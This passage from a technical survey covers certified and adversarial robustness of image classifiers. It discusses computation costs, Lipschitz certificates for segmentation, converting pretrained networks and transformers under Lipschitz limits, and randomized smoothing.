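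Generated images matter at least as much for adversarial training. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a smaller transformer trained on CIFAR-10 alone kept 56.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 73.8% when nine generated images were added for every real one. But further progress with adversarial training may take a very large amount of computation. Training the RobustBench leader took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and Brau and colleagues cite a forecast that closing the gap to a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰.

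Certified networks can't simply copy the transformer's design, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its slope grows with the size of the input, as the slope of x² does. Hu and colleagues tried versions of attention that do have a finite Lipschitz constant, but their certified accuracy was lower than LiResNet's. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

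### Certificates for every pixel

Lipschitz certificates also work for segmentation, where a network labels each pixel. Certifying the pixels separately is too conservative, because it assumes the attacker can use the whole perturbation on every pixel at once. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* treats the perturbation as a shared budget. In L2, changing the predicted label of a pixel with certified radius r uses at least r² of a total budget of ε², while pixels that are already wrong use none of it.

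Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and ε is 0.5. Separate certificates protect none of them, since every radius is below 0.5. But the squared radii are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.30. This exceeds ε², which is 0.25, so the attacker can change at most three of the four labels. For a whole image, the certifier adds up the squared radii from smallest to largest until the next one would push the total above ε². This gives a guaranteed minimum for pixel accuracy, though the true minimum may be higher, because the attacker may be unable to cause some of the output changes the certifier allows for.

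The method produced certificates for 1,024 × 1,024 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset in under 0.1 seconds each. This was about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing with comparable certificates, and fast enough for real-time use.

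## The cost of changing a pre-trained network

LipNeXt starts training from new orthogonal matrices, so it reuses none of the weights in an existing network. But many people who want a robust classifier already have an accurate one, trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images or on a larger collection, and would rather modify it than train a new one. The change they make determines how much of the original training they can keep.

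### Swapping the activation

Replacing the activation function keeps all the existing weights but changes the typical size of the signals between layers. If a unit's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 0.40 with ReLU, 0.37 with JumpReLU at a threshold of 0.4, and 0.32 with a bounded ReLU capped at 1. The next layer learned its weights for an average of 0.40, and a batch normalisation layer may have stored that average and will now subtract too much. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer. One pass through a sample of training images, without computing gradients, can update the stored averages, but only fine-tuning can adapt the weights.

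Erichson and colleagues found that JumpReLU, without fine-tuning, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one to two points. They tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the loss on ImageNet could be larger. A network with bounded ReLUs loses almost no accuracy if the cap is above nearly all the values that ordinary images produce, but a cap that high also has little effect on small perturbations.

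The remaining work is choosing the threshold. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so measuring clean accuracy on 50,000 held-out images takes about 1.3% of the computation in one training pass through ImageNet. Measuring accuracy under a ten-step attack takes about 40% of a training pass for each threshold. Trying ten thresholds this way takes about as much computation as four training passes, a small fraction of the original training.

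### Adding a rejection class

A rejection class adds one row to the last layer. In a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, this row has 2,048 weights and an offset, compared with about 25 million parameters in the rest of the network. The designs that learn a rejection class still train the whole network, using the old weights at most as a starting point. Training only the new row would be easier, but the earlier layers would respond to an attack exactly as before, and the attacker would only have the added task of keeping the rejection logit below the wrong class's logit.

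They also need adversarial examples. Each step of projected gradient descent takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much as an ordinary training step on the same image. With k attack steps and one training step,

cost of one pass through the data ≈ (k + 1) × cost of an ordinary pass

Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes about eleven times as much computation per epoch. On ImageNet, each epoch requires 14 million forward and backward passes instead of 1.28 million. A ResNet-50 is commonly trained for 90 epochs, so fine-tuning for just ten epochs with a ten-step attack (equivalent to 110 ordinary epochs) takes more computation than the original training. Repeating all 90 would be equivalent to 990 ordinary epochs. Developers also usually need several runs to find good settings, as Erichson and colleagues point out.

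Grosse and colleagues' method generates its examples only once. For ImageNet, generating them takes about as much computation as ten ordinary passes, and storing the images takes about 190 gigabytes at one byte per entry. But attackers easily evade a rejection class trained on such a fixed set.

The factor of eleven is slightly too high, because an attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters…*, put adversarial training at about nine times the computation of ordinary training, or 27 forward passes per image. At that rate, adversarially training a ResNet-50 for 90 passes through ImageNet would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, a fortieth of what the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench needed. Stalder and colleagues trained their largest CIFAR-10 network for 20 days on eight graphics processors.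 At the same speed, the ResNet-50 would take roughly 20 days on one processor. This is practical for a single network of that size, but the computation rises in proportion to the size of the model and the number of images.

Accuracy on clean images also falls. Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ReLU reached 68.8% on ImageNet, compared with about 76% for ordinary training. A rejection class can avoid some of this loss because the network doesn't have to label every altered image correctly, but it will also reject some ordinary images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would reject 2,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

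An abstain class with interval bounds makes even less use of the pre-trained weights, because weights throughout the network have to change before the bounds can be used to prove anything. Baharlouei and colleagues trained for 3,200 passes through CIFAR-10, which cover as many images as 125 passes through ImageNet.

### Rescaling trained layers

A Lipschitz limit might seem easier to add, since dividing a layer's weights by their spectral norm gives the layer a norm of exactly 1. Take a network of K layers with norms s₁ to s_K, and divide each layer's weights by its norm. If we also shrink the offsets to match, the logits become

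new logits = old logits / (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_K)

Every image keeps its label and the Lipschitz bound falls to 1, but the margin shrinks by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change. Ten layers of norm 3 give an original bound of 59,049. A lead of 10 between the top two logits then shrinks to 0.00017, which certifies a radius of 0.00012, or about 3% of one brightness step in a single pixel. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the GloRo experiments, whose bound was about 10⁷, the same lead would shrink to about 0.000001.

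Each offset must also be divided by the product of the norms of all layers up to and including its own. If we rescale only the weights, the signals in the tenth layer become 59,049 times smaller while the offsets stay the same size. The offsets then determine almost the entire output, and the network gives nearly every image the same label.

A gentler approach, clipping, lowers only the singular values that exceed the limit. If a layer has singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 and the limit is 1, dividing by the norm gives 1, 0.25 and 0.125, while clipping gives 1, 1 and 0.5. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, prefer clipping because division can produce a layer that behaves very differently from the original. Clipping also changes the layer, because it reduces the influence of directions that used to dominate,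 so the network needs further training to recover its accuracy.

Clipping the singular values of a convolution is harder than clipping those of a matrix, because a few filter weights control thousands of them. For example, a 1 × 1 filter with a single channel multiplies every pixel by the same number, so all its singular values are equal and none can change alone. Every 100 training steps, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues find the largest singular value and adjust the filter to lower it, rather than clipping the whole spectrum at once. This method works for any padding or spacing of the filter.

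### Batch normalisation and skip connections

In a finished network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, so we can merge it into the preceding convolution and measure the norm of the two together. During fine-tuning, however, these numbers keep changing. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues clipped the convolutions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the norms of the batch normalisation layers grew. They therefore clip the combination of the two layers.

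Removing batch normalisation is not always possible. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) tried removing it from DLA, a network that repeatedly merges the outputs of different layers. Without it, DLA could not learn at all under the default settings, even with clipped layers.

Skip connections also undo the Lipschitz limit, because they can double the bound at every block. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so its bound can reach 2¹⁶, or 65,536, even if each block's residual branch has a constant of 1. Halving each sum brings the bound back to 1, but it also divides the margins by 65,536. Parseval networks use this kind of averaging, which helps only if the network is trained with it and learns larger margins.

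Penalising the Lipschitz bound during training helps only partly. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) penalised the layer norms of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 63%, compared with about 70% for an ordinary ResNet-18, and its Lipschitz bound was 65,464. With a bound that large, the top logit would have to exceed every other logit by about 13,000 to certify an image at the usual radius of 36/255, so the certificates are almost worthless.

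### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Many large pre-trained models are transformers, and even the first step, measuring each layer's norm, fails for them. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers replace every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from multiplying pairs of tokens and applying softmax, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

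Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their proof starts with tokens that are single numbers. If there are N tokens x₁ to x_N, the output for token i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is proportional to e^(a · xᵢ · xⱼ)

and a is a learned number. When xᵢ = 0, all the products are zero, so every token gets a weight of 1/N and the output is the plain average. The slope of the output with respect to xᵢ at that point is

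a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N

The variance is unbounded, so the slope is too. With a = 1 and tokens of 0, 10 and −10, the output for the first token is 0. If we raise that token to 0.01, the weights become 0.332, 0.367 and 0.301, and the output rises to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the token. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.001 moves the output by 6.7, or about 6,700 times as much.

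Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are limited in range, as the pixel values of real images are. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes that the missing global bound is therefore not a significant limitation in practice. That is reasonable for a proof that only needs a finite constant, but a certificate needs a small one. Luo and colleagues point out that the bound grows with both the size of the input and the number of tokens. Layer normalisation, which transformers use to keep tokens at a standard size, doesn't solve the problem, because it divides each token by its own spread and so its slope becomes very large when that spread is close to zero.

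Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the product with a squared distance:

Pᵢⱼ is proportional to e^(−‖xᵢW − xⱼW‖² / √d)

Here W is a learned matrix and d is the number of entries in each vector being compared. A distant token now gets almost no weight, so it can't change the average much when xᵢ moves. This L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, although the proven bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. It also requires both tokens to pass through the same matrix W, so a pre-trained transformer that adopts it must discard at least one of its separate query and key matrices.

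### Converting pre-trained transformers

Few researchers have tried to turn ImageNet networks into Lipschitz-constrained ones. Gupta and Verma (2023) made the clearest attempt in *CertViT*, converting 14 pre-trained vision transformers. They first replaced ordinary attention with L2 attention and trained the new attention layers while keeping the other layers frozen. They then recorded each layer's inputs and outputs, and alternated between moving every weight towards zero by a small amount and adjusting the weights to keep the layer's outputs close to the recorded ones. They did this for all the layers in parallel, then fine-tuned the whole network as usual.

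The table shows six of the networks. The first three columns of percentages give clean accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network and original parameters | Original | With L2 attention | After constraint | Lipschitz bound | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16, 5.7 million | 63.0% | 62.5% | 57.9% | 10.9 | 21.7% |
| DeiT-T, 5.7 million | 72.6% | 71.8% | 67.2% | 13.6 | 17.3% |
| ViT-S/16, 22 million | 74.2% | 73.7% | 69.2% | 72.9 | 0% |
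| ViT-B/8, 86 million | 80.9% | 79.9% | 75.5% | 785 | 0% |
| ViT-L/16, 304 million | 82.6% | 81.9% | 77.8% | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 0% |
| Swin-L, 196 million | 81.5% | 79.8% | 73.9% | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 0% |

Replacing the attention lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points across all 14 networks. Adding the constraint brought the total drop to between 4.5 and 7.6 points, and only the two smallest networks in the table gained any certificates. The constraint greatly reduced the bounds, which had all been above 10²⁷, but those of the other 12 networks were still too large for certification. Gupta and Verma attribute this to the looseness of the bound, which grows with depth. Accuracy under projected gradient descent, measured on 1,000 images at the same small radius, rose by only one to five points.

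LiResNet, which was trained under a Lipschitz limit from the start, reached 45.6% accuracy on clean images. The converted ViT-T/16 is more accurate on clean images, but LiResNet certified 35.0% of images at this radius. The certificates for the two small transformers may also slightly overstate robustness, because Gupta and Verma estimated norms by power iteration.

Conversion takes much less computation than robust training. For ViT-B/8, the new attention and the constraint together took about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundredth of what the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench needed. Conversion also worked better on small convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network went from 86.4% to 82.1% clean accuracy and gained 57.3% certified accuracy. The original training and conversion together took about a quarter of the computation of GloRo training in the same tests.

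### Transformers trained under a limit

Starting from scratch has not solved the problem for large transformers. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with a fixed limit on every weight matrix. They removed layer normalisation and divided the products inside attention by d instead of √d. In a model with N layers, they replaced each skip connection with

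output = ((N − 1)/N) · input + (1/N) · block(input)

The 145-million-parameter model had a Lipschitz bound of 10 when every matrix was limited to norm 1. It predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary model. Raising the limit to 16 increased accuracy to 39.5%, but it also increased the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

The model's real sensitivity is probably far lower than its bound of 10²⁶⁴. In a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside this model was 160, while the ordinary model reached 148,480. But a certificate has to rely on the bound, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Small models reached much lower bounds; for example, a three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare's text had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the held-out text correctly. These bounds measure changes by the root-mean-square size of the most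 affected token, so they are not directly comparable with the L2 bounds for image classifiers.

The certified networks with the best results don't use attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a vision transformer that uses shifts instead, and *LipNeXt* does the same because attention lacks an easily controlled bound. Both designs lose whatever a pre-trained transformer had learned in its attention weights.

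### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz bound for the network, so it works with attention, batch normalisation and any activation. The noise it adds to each copy of an image is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. If p_A is the probability of the winning class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up, the certified L2 radius is

radius = (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

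where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. Brau and colleagues explain that this is a Lipschitz certificate in disguise. Averaging over the noise makes Ψ⁻¹ of each class's probability a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however steep the original network is.

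Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the method estimates it by running the network on random copies of the input, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. The number of copies limits the radius. If we accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate and every copy gets the same label, then with σ = 0.25, 100 copies give a certified radius of 0.37, 1,000 give 0.62 and 100,000 give 0.95.

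Smoothing takes a full forward pass for each noisy copy of an image. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each would take five billion forward passes, as much computation as 1,300 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet. Smoothing therefore moves computation from training to use. A full run of adversarial training takes as much computation as 990 ordinary epochs, which would be enough to certify about 38,000 images with 100,000 copies each, or 3.8 million with 1,000 copies each. Someone with a few important images to classify may prefer smoothing, but it would hardly be practical for a service that handles millions a day.

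A network trained on clean images often fails on noisy ones, which makes p_A small and the certificates poor. Fine-tuning on noisy images helps and takes almost no more computation than ordinary training, but it changes the weights and usually lowers clean accuracy. Denoised smoothing, which Gupta and Verma describe, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and puts a separate network in front to remove the noise. This denoiser has to be trained on pairs of clean and noisy images, and it has to process every noisy copy. The accuracy of the resulting certified classifier depends on how well the denoiser restores the details that the classifier uses.

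### Filtering the input

Stalder and colleagues' preprocessor also adds Gaussian noise, but it needs only one copy of the image. It then applies a bilateral filter several times. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted towards those that are close and similar in colour, so it smooths faint patterns without blurring edges. Ten rounds take 3.6 million operations for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10 billion for one pass through a medium-sized WideResNet. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels, but filtering it would take only about 2% of the computation in a ResNet-50.

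The preprocessor gives no certificate, and using it also changes the network, because Stalder and colleagues applied it throughout training. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 74.5% to 67.9% and raised its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 0.2% to 36.5%, without adversarial training. But when the attack averaged its gradients over two draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 18.9%. Averaging over more draws might lower it further.

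The preprocessor worked better alongside adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.60% to 69.60%, or to 67.2% when the attack averaged over the noise. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter also masks gradients, so they wrote an attack that works through the filter but skips the noise. The preprocessor still helped under this attack, but the extra gains at large perturbations mostly disappeared.

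They also trained a small network on ten ImageNet classes with 1,300 images each. Noise and filtering raised accuracy against perturbations of 4/255 from 10.9% to 37.9%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. Noise alone did just as well, at 38.2%.
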